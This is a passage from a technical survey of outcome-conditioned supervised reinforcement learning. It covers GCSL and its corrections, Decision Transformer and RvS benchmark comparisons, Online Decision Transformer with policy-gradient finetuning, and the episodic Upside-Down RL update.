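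$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} c(g \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)$$

where $c(g \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent was pursuing $g$. The second step applies the Bayes update from the background section to this average, so that $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a)$.

The update improves on the average policy for every goal. But the average policy may be much worse at reaching $g$ than the old policy for $g$, so the updated policy for $g$ may still be worse than the old one.

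A simplified version of one of their examples, with one state and two actions, illustrates this. Action A reaches goal 1 in 70% of attempts and goal 2 in the other 30%. Action B reaches goal 2 in 40% of attempts and otherwise reaches neither goal. The agent pursues each goal half the time and starts with the best policy, choosing A for goal 1 and B for goal 2.

Half the actions in the first batch are therefore A. Of all the episodes, 15% reach goal 2 through A and 20% reach it through B. The policy fitted for goal 2 now chooses A with probability $0.15/0.35$, or 43%, and its success rate falls from 40% to 36%. A also becomes more common in the next batch, because the agent now uses it for both goals. Although the loop started from the best policy and every fit was exact, the probability of choosing A for goal 2 rises to 65%, then 78%, and eventually approaches 100%, where the success rate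 is 30%.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that performance can fall with every round. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because the fault is in the distribution that the policy learns to reproduce. The paper also notes that averaging has no effect if the agent visits different states for different goals, and that pooling the data can even help if the goals require similar actions. The danger is greatest when goals share states but need different actions. If the agent pursues only one goal, there is no averaging and the method reduces to RWR, which does improve performance.

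Their remedy, normalised outcome-conditioned behaviour cloning, divides out the average. The learner trains a second policy $\pi_N(a \mid s)$ on the same data without the goal as an input, so its ideal result is $\bar\pi$. The ratio of the two fitted policies is proportional to $P(g \mid s,a)$, and the learner applies it to the old policy for the same goal:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

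In the two-action example, each round now multiplies the odds of B for goal 2 by $0.4/0.3$. Starting from an even split, the probability of B passes 90% after eight rounds.

The ratio needs another correction in multi-step tasks, because $P(g \mid s,a)$ reflects what the average policy does later, not what the policy for $g$ would do. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard any trajectory whose probability changes by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ when the new goal replaces the original one. The final policy's value is then within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best possible, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.006. They didn't discard any trajectories in their main experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

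Normalisation gave a median improvement of only 3% on GCSL's own five tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues then made the data less balanced. The median improvement was 149% when 95% of the actions in a fixed dataset were deliberately suboptimal, and 62% when goals were drawn from a narrower distribution. They suggest that the original benchmark is accidentally easy because its data are close to uniform.

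### Three weights for relabelled data

GCSL gives a direct route and a long detour the same weight if both end at the same state. In *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (2022), Yang, Lu and colleagues trained it on random movements of a point in a plane, and the resulting policy took detours to its goals. Their method, weighted GCSL, is for fixed datasets and for tasks that give a reward of 1 at every step spent at the goal, so arriving early earns more. For an action at step $t$ with the state at step $i$ as its goal, the weight is

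$$w_{t,i} = \gamma^{\,i-t}\;\times\;\min\big(e^{A(s_t, a_t, g)},\, 10\big)\;\times\;\epsilon(A)$$

The first factor favours short routes. With a discount factor of 0.98, a goal reached 5 steps later has a weight of 0.90, and one reached 40 steps later has a weight of 0.45.

The second factor is the exponential weight from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with a separate advantage for each goal. AWR computes advantages from observed returns. Weighted GCSL instead trains an action-value network with the Bellman equation and uses the one-step advantage estimate $r + \gamma V(s', g) - V(s, g)$.

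The third factor is 1 for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of advantages exceed it. This helps when several routes lead to the goal and a Gaussian policy would otherwise learn their average.

Yang and colleagues proved that the discount weight gives a tighter lower bound than GCSL's. This is a weak argument for the weight, because any weight below 1 tightens the bound by shrinking its negative terms, and maximizing a tighter bound can still give a worse policy. Their theory also requires the advantage weight to be at least 1, which loosens the bound again. The argument from AWR is a better reason to use the advantage weight. Yang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the three weights together give a policy at least as good as the relabelled data.

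The experiments covered ten tasks, each with an "expert" dataset from a trained policy and a "random" dataset from random actions. The table shows the average return over five seeds on some of the harder datasets and one easy one. HER is the value-based method from *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained on the same fixed data.

| Dataset | GCSL | Weighted GCSL | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, random | 30.8 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
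| Push a block, expert | 28.6 | 39.1 | 31.5 |
| Push a block, random | 5.0 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Pick up a block, random | 3.1 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Pose a robot hand, expert | 0.6 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Pose a robot hand, random | 4.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

Weighted GCSL beat plain GCSL on all 20 datasets. Plain GCSL beat HER on seven of the ten expert datasets but lost to it on eight of the ten random ones. Relabelling was still essential for learning from random data. Without it, goal-conditioned imitation scored 1.4 even on the easy task of reaching a point.

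Yang and colleagues added each of the three weights to GCSL separately. All three helped, but the two that use advantages helped more, so most of the improvement came from the value network, which GCSL was meant to avoid.

### Learning from missed goals

Relabelling also discards information. If the agent aims for one place and ends up at another, GCSL learns how to reach the second place but not that the same actions failed to reach the first. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) adds this information in a method called GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF). The method trains a network to estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

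Each trajectory supplies two kinds of training example. For a relabelled goal, the target for the recorded action is 1, and a smaller term pushes the estimates for all actions towards 0 so that the network doesn't output 1 everywhere. For the original goal, the target is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the final state is to that goal. A second network learns this measure from the trajectories. It treats states a few steps apart in one trajectory as close, and states far apart or from different trajectories as distant. The designer therefore doesn't have to define a distance, which is hard when the agent observes, for example, laser range readings instead of coordinates.

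Zhang and colleagues compared GCSL-NF with GCSL, weighted GCSL, two HER-based methods and contrastive RL, which learns by contrasting the states that follow an action with states from other trajectories. On five tasks with discrete actions, GCSL-NF matched or beat all of them. Only GCSL-NF reliably learned to push an object, and its lead was clearest when the agent had to navigate by laser readings. On a pushing task with continuous actions, it did about as well as contrastive RL, while GCSL and a HER-based method failed to learn. In an ablation on navigation around an obstacle, the agent got stuck when trained with relabelled goals alone and learned slowly with original goals alone.

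Another experiment tested whether self-imitation reinforces a policy's existing bias. Before training, Zhang and colleagues took 10 gradient steps that taught the policy to move right whatever the goal. GCSL and weighted GCSL never recovered, because they treated every rightward trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach a goal on the right. GCSL-NF and contrastive RL recovered almost fully. GCSL-NF also handled noisy sensors and actions better, but with 7.5% noise of either kind it barely improved during training.

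GCSL-NF needs no reward function, but it still estimates values. Its network predicts whether an action will lead to the original goal, which is close to an action value, and training the network on final states resembles fitting observed returns. With continuous actions, a separate policy network learns to maximise this estimate, as in actor-critic methods.

### Scores against value-based methods

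*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed data, with 85 datasets covering robot movement, object manipulation and drawing. One of its six reference methods is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC), which amounts to fitting GCSL once without collecting more data. The other five learn value functions. GCIVL and GCIQL estimate the values of the best policy, and HIQL uses such values to choose intermediate subgoals as well as actions. CRL, the contrastive method, estimates the values of the policy that collected the data. QRL learns a kind of distance between states.

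The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five test goals and eight seeds.

| Task and data | GCBC | Best value-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 24 | 91 (HIQL) |
| Same maze, short trajectories only | 3 | 67 (HIQL) |
| Four-legged robot, maze with random teleporters | 26 | 53 (CRL) |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 8 | 89 (HIQL) |
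| Robot arm moving one cube | 6 | 68 (GCIQL) |
| Robot arm solving a 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 95 (GCIQL) |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball, separate walking and dribbling data | 24 | 21 (GCIVL) |

GCBC came first on the last task but was far behind on most of the others that at least one method could solve. On some of the hardest tasks, such as arranging four cubes, every method scored zero.

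The comparison with CRL is the most informative, because both methods depend on how often an action led to the goal under the old policy. GCBC multiplies the old policy's probabilities by this frequency, so it keeps choosing mediocre actions that were common in the data. CRL estimates this frequency and trains a policy to favour the actions with the highest estimates. In the large maze, CRL reached the goal in 83% of attempts and GCBC in 24%.

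These scores look very different from those in the GCSL paper, but the tests differ in at least three ways. GCSL's original episodes lasted 50 steps, while the longest OGBench tasks need about 1,000 steps for the four-legged robot and about 3,000 for the humanoid. GCSL also collected new data with each improved policy, and learning was much slower in its ablation without this. Several OGBench datasets contain no single trajectory from the start to the goal, so the agent has to combine parts of different ones. The choice of test goals also affects the gap. On an older version of the large maze with only one test goal, GCBC scored about 40% and HIQL 87%.

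## Decision Transformer and its online version

The policies in the last section choose an action from the current state and a goal. Decision Transformer also uses the recent history of the episode. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated a trajectory as a sequence and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict its actions. The method fits a conditioned policy once to a fixed dataset, whereas Upside-Down RL goes on to collect new data and refit.

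### Trajectories as sequences

Decision Transformer turns a trajectory into a list of tokens, three for each time step: the return-to-go, the state and the action.

$$G_1, s_1, a_1, G_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, G_T, s_T, a_T$$

The list contains returns-to-go rather than rewards because the network has to choose actions that fit a desired future, and past rewards don't specify one. Training repeats four steps:

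1. Pick a random stretch of $K$ consecutive steps, which gives $3K$ tokens. This context window was 20 steps for locomotion tasks, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong.
2. Convert each token to a vector, using a separate linear layer for each of the three kinds of token, and add a learned vector for the time step. The three tokens of one step share this vector.
3. Pass the vectors through the transformer.
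4. Read a predicted action from the output at each state token, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

The transformer combines information from different tokens through self-attention. It computes three vectors for each token $j$: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a content vector $v_j$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the content vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_{j'}}}$$

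A token therefore draws most on the earlier tokens whose keys match its query. The restriction $j \le i$ hides later tokens, so the network predicts $a_t$ from $G_t$, $s_t$ and the earlier steps in the window, but not from $a_t$ itself.

For continuous actions the loss is the squared error, averaged over the window:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} (a_t - \hat a_t)^2$$

Decision Transformer uses the log loss for discrete actions. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this wasn't necessary for good performance.

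With discrete actions, the ideal result is the conditioned fit from the background section, with the recent history in place of the state. In a Markov environment, the history adds no information about what will happen next. But it can help because a dataset often mixes several policies, and the recent actions can help identify which one was acting. Shortening the window to a single step cut the score from 267.5 to 73.9 on the Atari game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong.

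### Asking for a return

At test time the user chooses a target return, and the network takes this target and the starting state and outputs an action. After each step the program subtracts the reward from the target, as in Upside-Down RL, so $G_{t+1} = G_t - r_t$. Decision Transformer has no horizon input, but in episodes of fixed length the time step gives the same information.

The target return is difficult to choose without testing the policy. Chen and colleagues used roughly an expert's return for two of the locomotion tasks and half of that for the third, whose datasets contain lower returns. For the Atari game Qbert, they used about five times the highest return in the data. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), not knowing the right target can add a lot of tuning, which is awkward for a method meant to learn without acting in the environment. A high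 target is also misleading if it is based on returns that came from luck.

In one small experiment, Chen and colleagues had the network generate its own target return. They trained it to predict both returns and actions from 1,000 random walks of 10 steps on a graph with 20 nodes, with a reward of $-1$ for every step spent away from the goal. At test time, they multiplied the predicted probability of each return by a preference for short paths, and the network then generated actions to match. Its paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them joined parts of different walks. But the graph was small and deterministic, and random walks covered it well.

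### The original results

The Atari tests used 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had collected during training, or 500,000 transitions. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline version of Q-learning that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. The cloning baseline used the same transformer without the return tokens. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player. Each score for Decision Transformer and cloning is an average over three seeds.

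| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL on three of the four Atari games. Its lead over CQL on Breakout is uncertain, because its scores varied by almost 100 points between seeds. The return tokens helped on Breakout and Pong but made little difference on the other two games.

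The locomotion tests used nine D4RL datasets, three for each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker). "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data were collected while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data are an equal mix from the medium policy and an expert. A score of 100 matches an expert. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9, plain behavior cloning 46.4 and advantage-weighted regression 34.3.

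Decision Transformer's comparison with CQL was unfair to CQL because it took CQL's scores from the CQL paper, which used an older version of the datasets with known faults. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6, ahead of Decision Transformer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Decision Transformer amounts to imitating the best trajectories by comparing it with behavior cloning on the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. On eight datasets without expert data, including two for a simple reaching task, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7 and Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. On Atari, where data were scarce, cloning the top 10% did much worse than Decision Transformer, scoring 2.5 on Pong and 28.5 on Breakout. Using every trajectory seems to help most with small datasets.

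The key-to-door task tested whether the method could connect an early action with a much later reward. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a door in the third room. It receives a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. All the training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time.

| Training data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, successes only |
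|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random trajectories | 71.8% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 94.6% | 13.3% | 95.1% |

Hindsight labels worked well when rewards were delayed, as they had in the delayed-reward tests of Upside-Down RL. But cloning the successful episodes worked as well as Decision Transformer, so most of the advantage came from the labels rather than the transformer's attention.

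Chen and colleagues also moved all the reward in Hopper to the last step of each episode. On the medium data, Decision Transformer's score fell only from 67.6 to 60.7, while CQL's fell from 58.0 to 5.2. CQL's drop depends partly on how researchers run the algorithm. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, made the same change to the rewards and got 73.9 for CQL and 73.4 for Decision Transformer on this task.

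### A plain network in place of the transformer

Emmons and colleagues tested how much of this success depended on a transformer. Their network, RvS, had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and no memory of earlier steps. They appended the requested outcome to the state. In one version the outcome was the average reward over the rest of the episode, and in another it was a state that the agent reached later. They tested RvS on 26 datasets in four groups.

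| Group | RvS, return | RvS, goal | Decision Transformer | Best value-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (12) | 54.7 | – | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 25.6 | 53.5 | 19.8 | 50.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (3) | 1.0 | 54.0 | – | 48.2 |
| GCSL's goal-reaching tasks (5) | – | 62.0 | – | – |

When conditioned on returns, the small network scored close to the transformer on locomotion and slightly higher in the mazes. Decision Transformer ran on only 18 of the 26 datasets, and in the mazes it used its default settings, while Emmons and colleagues had tuned their own network carefully. The tests therefore show that these scores don't require a transformer, but they don't rule out that a transformer could score higher.

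The choice of outcome to condition on mattered much more than the architecture. In the kitchen tasks, switching from returns to goals raised the average score from 1 to 54, only slightly above the 51.5 of plain cloning. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise. However, a goal-conditioned policy also gets extra information from the user, who has to know which state earns the reward.

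Network capacity also mattered, because a conditioned policy has to represent poor behaviour as well as good, and so needs a larger network than a policy that learns only one way to act. This may explain why Kumar, Peng and Levine needed advantage weights in Reward-Conditioned Policies, while RvS did not. Wider networks helped on Hopper and in the kitchen environment. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on one kitchen dataset but hurt on Hopper and in a maze.

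These settings are hard to choose offline. On the kitchen tasks, settings with almost the same error on held-out data earned returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. The best return to request was equally hard to predict. On a Walker dataset that mixed medium and expert data, requesting a return of 100 earned 70, but requesting 110 earned 105. The network had learned the medium and expert behaviours but nothing in between.

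RvS was weak on random data, averaging 3.8 on the three random locomotion datasets, while CQL averaged 10.1. On the GCSL tasks, RvS averaged 62 to GCSL's 58, although it learned from a fixed set of random trajectories and GCSL trained online. But that lead came entirely from the door task, and GCSL scored higher on the other four.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved on Decision Transformer by adding value estimates or by changing how the requested return enters the network. The next table gives averages over the same nine locomotion datasets. The scores for RvS, filtered cloning and CQL come from Emmons and colleagues, and most of the others come from Yang and Zhang. TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are value-based methods that keep the policy close to the data. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to its objective. IQL learns values without estimating those of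 unseen actions, then clones the recorded actions with advantage weights.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RvS, conditioned on return | 71.7 |
| Cloning the top 10% of trajectories | 74.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 |
| IQL | 76.5 |
| CQL, rerun | 80.6 |
| Decoupled Decision Transformer | 82.6 |
| QCS (transformer with action values) | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT (transformer with action values) | 95.2 |

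The simplest methods are within a few points of each other, and the clear leaders both train an action-value function. The gap is much larger in the medium-sized mazes. Decision Transformer reached the goal in about 4% and 1% of attempts on two datasets, compared with about 70% for IQL and 86% and 76% for Q-Align DT. Few trajectories in these datasets reach the goal, so the agent has to stitch parts of different trajectories together.

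The decoupled version comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. They point out that most of the return tokens are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward between them, and in standard problems a past reward adds nothing to the states and actions already in the window. Their network leaves the returns out of the sequence, which shortens it from $3K$ to $2K$ tokens. Instead, the latest return $G_t$ rescales and shifts the transformer's output $x$ just before the action layer:

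$$x \;\mapsto\; \gamma(G_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(x) + \beta(G_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ standardises the output, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions. The average rose from 75.0 for Wang and colleagues' own run of Decision Transformer to 82.6, although almost half of the total gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium. The gain came from multiplying the request into the network, not from removing the redundant tokens. When Wang and colleagues only hid the older return tokens from the original network, the average was 75.3. The first experiments with Upside-Down RL had also found that multiplying the request in worked better than appending it.

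Decision Transformer was expected to do well with sparse rewards, and two recent studies tested this. One of them, *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025), compared it with CQL and IQL on four datasets for a four-legged robot. In the sparse version, the top quarter of trajectories earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. Decision Transformer averaged 98.5 with sparse rewards, ahead of CQL at 96.9 and IQL at 83.3, but its lead over CQL came from a single dataset. With ordinary rewards it averaged 97.2, behind CQL at 105.4 and IQL at 110.6. Its scores barely changed with the type of reward, but it took much more computation to train.

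Omori and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with a simpler method, filtered cloning, which trains a small two-layer network to imitate only the top 10% of trajectories. On the nine locomotion datasets with all the reward at the last step, filtered cloning averaged 78.2 and Decision Transformer 75.4. Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine, although some margins were tiny and scores varied by about six points between seeds. On two robot-arm tasks, where filtered cloning trained only on the successful trajectories, it succeeded in 89% of attempts and Decision Transformer in 86%. Filtered cloning also had half as many parameters and trained three times as fast.

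This result fits the theory in the section on success conditioning. With a single pass/fail reward at the end, conditioning on the return and discarding the failures have the same ideal fit. The transformer could still benefit from learning from the failures. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on only the top 10% of trajectories, its locomotion average fell to 72.9, so it seems to learn from the weaker ones, but this wasn't enough to beat the smaller network.

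### How closely the return follows the request

A conditioned policy could still be useful if it achieved whatever return the user requested. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Yang and Zhang, who requested returns across the whole scale, got much worse results. The root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved returns averaged 21.4 points for Decision Transformer and 9.0 for Q-Align DT.

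Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no request can make a policy exceed the best behaviour it has learned. On HalfCheetah medium, Decision Transformer scores 42.6. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that matched every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher ones would have a gap of about 25, while one that always scored 42.6 would have a gap of about 30. Decision Transformer's gap was 29.2, so its score barely depended on the request. Q-Align DT scored 65.3 on this dataset, which makes a gap of about 12 unavoidable. Its measured gap was 12.4, so its scores followed the requests closely, but much of the reduction in the gap comes from its higher maximum score.

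### Online Decision Transformer

A policy fitted to fixed data can't discover behaviour that the data lack. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) lets the agent keep learning by acting after its offline training. The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for each input, so it has no way to explore. The online version instead outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a learned mean and variance for each component of the action, and is trained by maximum likelihood.

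Maximum likelihood alone would shrink the variance as the network learned to predict its own actions. Zheng and colleagues therefore required the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are, to stay above a floor $\beta$:

$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \ge \beta$$

Here $J$ is the log loss per step and $H$ is the entropy averaged over the $K$ steps of the window. In practice the network minimises $J - \lambda H$, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the entropy is below the floor and lowers it when above. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a similar constraint but sets the floor for every step. Averaging over the window lets the agent act with little randomness in some states as long as it explores in others.

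After offline training with this loss, the method works as follows:

1. Fill a replay buffer with the highest-return trajectories in the offline data.
2. Play one episode with randomly sampled actions, starting from a request for twice an expert's return.
3. Add the episode to the buffer and drop the oldest one.
4. Relabel the buffer's trajectories with the returns that actually followed each step, and take 300 gradient steps on random stretches of them. Then go back to step 2.

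The loop resembles Srivastava and colleagues' Upside-Down RL algorithm, but it keeps the request fixed. Zheng and colleagues also tried requests that rose with the returns in the buffer, and these did worse. Without relabelling, learning soon stalled at a low return. A version with deterministic actions became unstable and got worse with further training.

The table shows the scores before and after 200,000 steps of online training, averaged over ten seeds.

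| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 → 97.5 | 63.8 → 66.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.9 → 76.9 | 73.7 → 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 → 42.2 | 47.4 → 47.4 |
| Average of eight locomotion datasets | 69.4 → 75.6 | 74.0 → 74.7 |
| Small maze | 53.1 → 88.5 | 87.1 → 89.5 |
| Small maze, diverse data | 50.2 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 56.8 |

On the locomotion tasks, online training improved the online Decision Transformer about nine times as much as it improved implicit Q-learning (IQL), but IQL started higher and the two finished almost level. The transformer made more than 60% of its total gain on the Hopper medium dataset and didn't improve on HalfCheetah.

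Online training also made the policy less responsive to the requested return. Before it, the return achieved on Hopper rose with the request until the request reached about 0.85 on a normalised scale. Afterwards, the return levelled off at a request of about 0.1, so almost any request produced the same behaviour. Zheng and colleagues interpreted this as the network converging to a single policy. Ashley and colleagues described a similar loss of low-return behaviour in online Upside-Down RL.

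### Why relabelled returns break policy gradients

Online Decision Transformer still improves only by imitation. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) argued that this is too weak when the offline data are poor. The supervised loss teaches the network how the action should change with the requested return, but to improve, the agent needs to know how the return will change with the action. The paper's method, ODT+TD3, keeps the supervised loss and adds a small gradient from TD3, a value-based algorithm that adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher estimated value. The paper also tested PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, but it performed badly.

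Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, traced this failure to relabelling. PPO and GRPO take several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. Both methods correct for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each action's contribution by the ratio

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}$$

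where $g$ is the requested return. The correction is valid only if the denominator is the probability with which the agent actually chose the action. The agent acted on its original high request, but relabelling replaces that request with the return it achieved. The denominator then belongs to a request that the agent never received.

Suppose in some state the old policy sprints with probability 0.8 when the request is 100 and 0.1 when it is 40. The agent receives a request for 100, sprints, falls over and earns 40. After relabelling, the record shows a sprint under a request for 40. If many episodes with a request for 100 earn 40 whatever the agent does, sprints make up 80% of their relabelled records instead of the 10% assumed in the formula, so sprints get eight times too much weight.

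The wrong denominator also makes the ratio erratic. If an update raises the probability of sprinting by 0.1, the ratio goes from 1 to 2 instead of 1.125. PPO and GRPO clip large changes in the ratio, so records with the wrong denominator soon stop contributing properly. The update also changes what the policy does when the request is 40, although the next episode will again begin with a request for 100.

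Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because its loss never uses the probability of the recorded action. Any action that came before a return of 40 is a valid example of how to earn 40. TD3 avoids the problem too, since it learns values from individual transitions and needs no ratio. In experiments by Luo and Zhu, GRPO with relabelled returns made some early progress on Hopper and then collapsed, and it learned nothing on a task where a robot hand opens a door. Removing the relabelling made training stable in both cases.

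### Training with policy gradients alone

Luo and Zhu therefore kept the original requests in the data and dropped the supervised loss. Their main method, GRPO-DT, starts from an ordinary pretrained Decision Transformer. In its language-model form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, and this failed for a walking robot, whose actions can lead to very different results. GRPO-DT compares short pieces of behaviour instead:

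1. Play an episode, and pick several states from it as restart points, favouring states where the policy's actions vary most.
2. Reset the simulator to a restart point, and play a group of short sub-trajectories from there.
3. Continue each sub-trajectory for another 30 to 400 steps with the policy's mean action, and add up the discounted rewards. These extra steps only measure how good the sub-trajectory was.
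4. Normalise each sub-trajectory's reward within its group, as GRPO does with the answers to one prompt, to get its advantage.
5. Update the policy with the clipped importance ratio for the whole sub-trajectory, while keeping its entropy above a floor.

Every sub-trajectory in a group starts from the same state with the same request, so differences in reward reflect the actions and any randomness in the environment. Mixing different starting states made learning unstable. Luo and Zhu also adapted PPO, using a learned value function and a separate ratio for each step. The table shows average scores over three seeds.

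| Tasks and offline data | Online Decision Transformer | ODT+TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Robot hand | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Small mazes | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

The gap is widest where the offline data are poor. Random trajectories contain little good behavior for conditioned imitation to copy, while policy gradients can still learn from small differences in reward. GRPO-DT had the highest average on two groups and was close to the best on the other two. PPO-DT failed completely on some robot-hand tasks and one maze.

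The comparison favours Luo and Zhu's methods in one respect, because every method had the same number of training rounds but theirs interacted with the environment several to tens of times more. However, they needed far fewer gradient steps, 2,048 per round compared with 76,800 for Online Decision Transformer. This trade-off suits a fast simulator but not a physical robot, where interaction is expensive and one usually cannot reset to an exact earlier state. For such cases, Luo and Zhu offer a version that scores sampled actions with a learned action-value function, which also performed well.

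Policy-gradient training changes the role of the return token. Every episode starts from the same high target return, and the target is never relabelled with the return the episode achieved, so the network is not trained further to produce other returns. The token then serves mainly to elicit the best behaviour from pretraining, which the policy gradient improves using the rewards.

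## The iteration the methods share

Upside-Down RL, GCSL and Online Decision Transformer repeat the same loop. The agent acts under a command, and the learner relabels the trajectories with what they achieved and fits the next policy to them. In a 2025 analysis, Štrupl and colleagues reduced this loop to a single update, episodic Upside-Down RL (eUDRL). Like reward-weighted regression (RWR), eUDRL multiplies an old policy by a success probability, but in eUDRL both factors are averages over the commands the agent was following when it acted.

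### Making the command part of the state

Any Markov decision process becomes a command-extended problem if the command joins the state. An extended state is a triple $(s, h, g)$, where $s$ is the original state, $h$ is the number of steps left and $g$ is the goal. A function $\rho$, the goal map, gives the goal that each state satisfies. The extended problem has three rules:

1. Each episode starts with a state and a command $(h, g)$. The distribution of starting commands is fixed, though it may depend on the state.
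2. At each step the original state changes as usual, $h$ falls by 1 and $g$ stays the same.
3. The episode ends when $h$ reaches 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if $\rho(s) = g$, and it never receives any other reward.

Because the reward is 0 or 1, the expected return is a probability:

$$V^\pi(s,h,g) = P\big(\rho(s_{t+h}) = g \mid s_t = s,\ \text{command } (h,g);\ \pi\big)$$

The action value $Q^\pi((s,h,g),a)$ is the same probability when the first action is $a$. Averaging $V$ over starting states and commands gives the goal-reaching objective. In GCSL's version, every episode starts with the same horizon $T$.

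If the goal is to reach a state, $\rho(s)$ is $s$. If the goal is a return, the state must also include the reward collected so far, and $\rho(s)$ is that number. An agent that must collect a total reward of 10 and already has 3 needs 7 more, the same as an Upside-Down RL agent whose requested return has fallen to 7.

Standard RL algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy for this extended problem. The methods in this report use a different procedure.

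### The update

A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps from one episode. It starts in a state $s_0$ with an action $a_0$, under a command $(h_0, g_0)$, and ends $l$ steps later in a state $s_l$. The eUDRL learner ignores the original command and treats $a_0$ as the right action for the command that the segment fulfilled, $(l, \rho(s_l))$:

$$\pi_{n+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}\big[\log \pi(a_0 \mid s_0,\, l,\, \rho(s_l))\big]$$

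With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the policy, $\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g)$ is the fraction of segments of length $h$ from $s$ to $g$ whose first action is $a$. If there are no such segments, the fraction is undefined, and Štrupl and colleagues give every action the same probability.

The next step is to express the new policy in terms of the old one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of $a$ is proportional to the chance that a segment of length $h$ from $s$ begins with $a$ and ends at $g$. The agent chose $a$ under some command $(h', g')$ that the relabelled record no longer contains, so the calculation has to sum over every command it could have been:

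$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s,h,g) \;\propto\; \sum_{h' \ge h}\,\sum_{g'} w(h',g')\;\pi_n(a \mid s,h',g')\;P(g \text{ after } h \text{ steps} \mid s,a,h',g')$$

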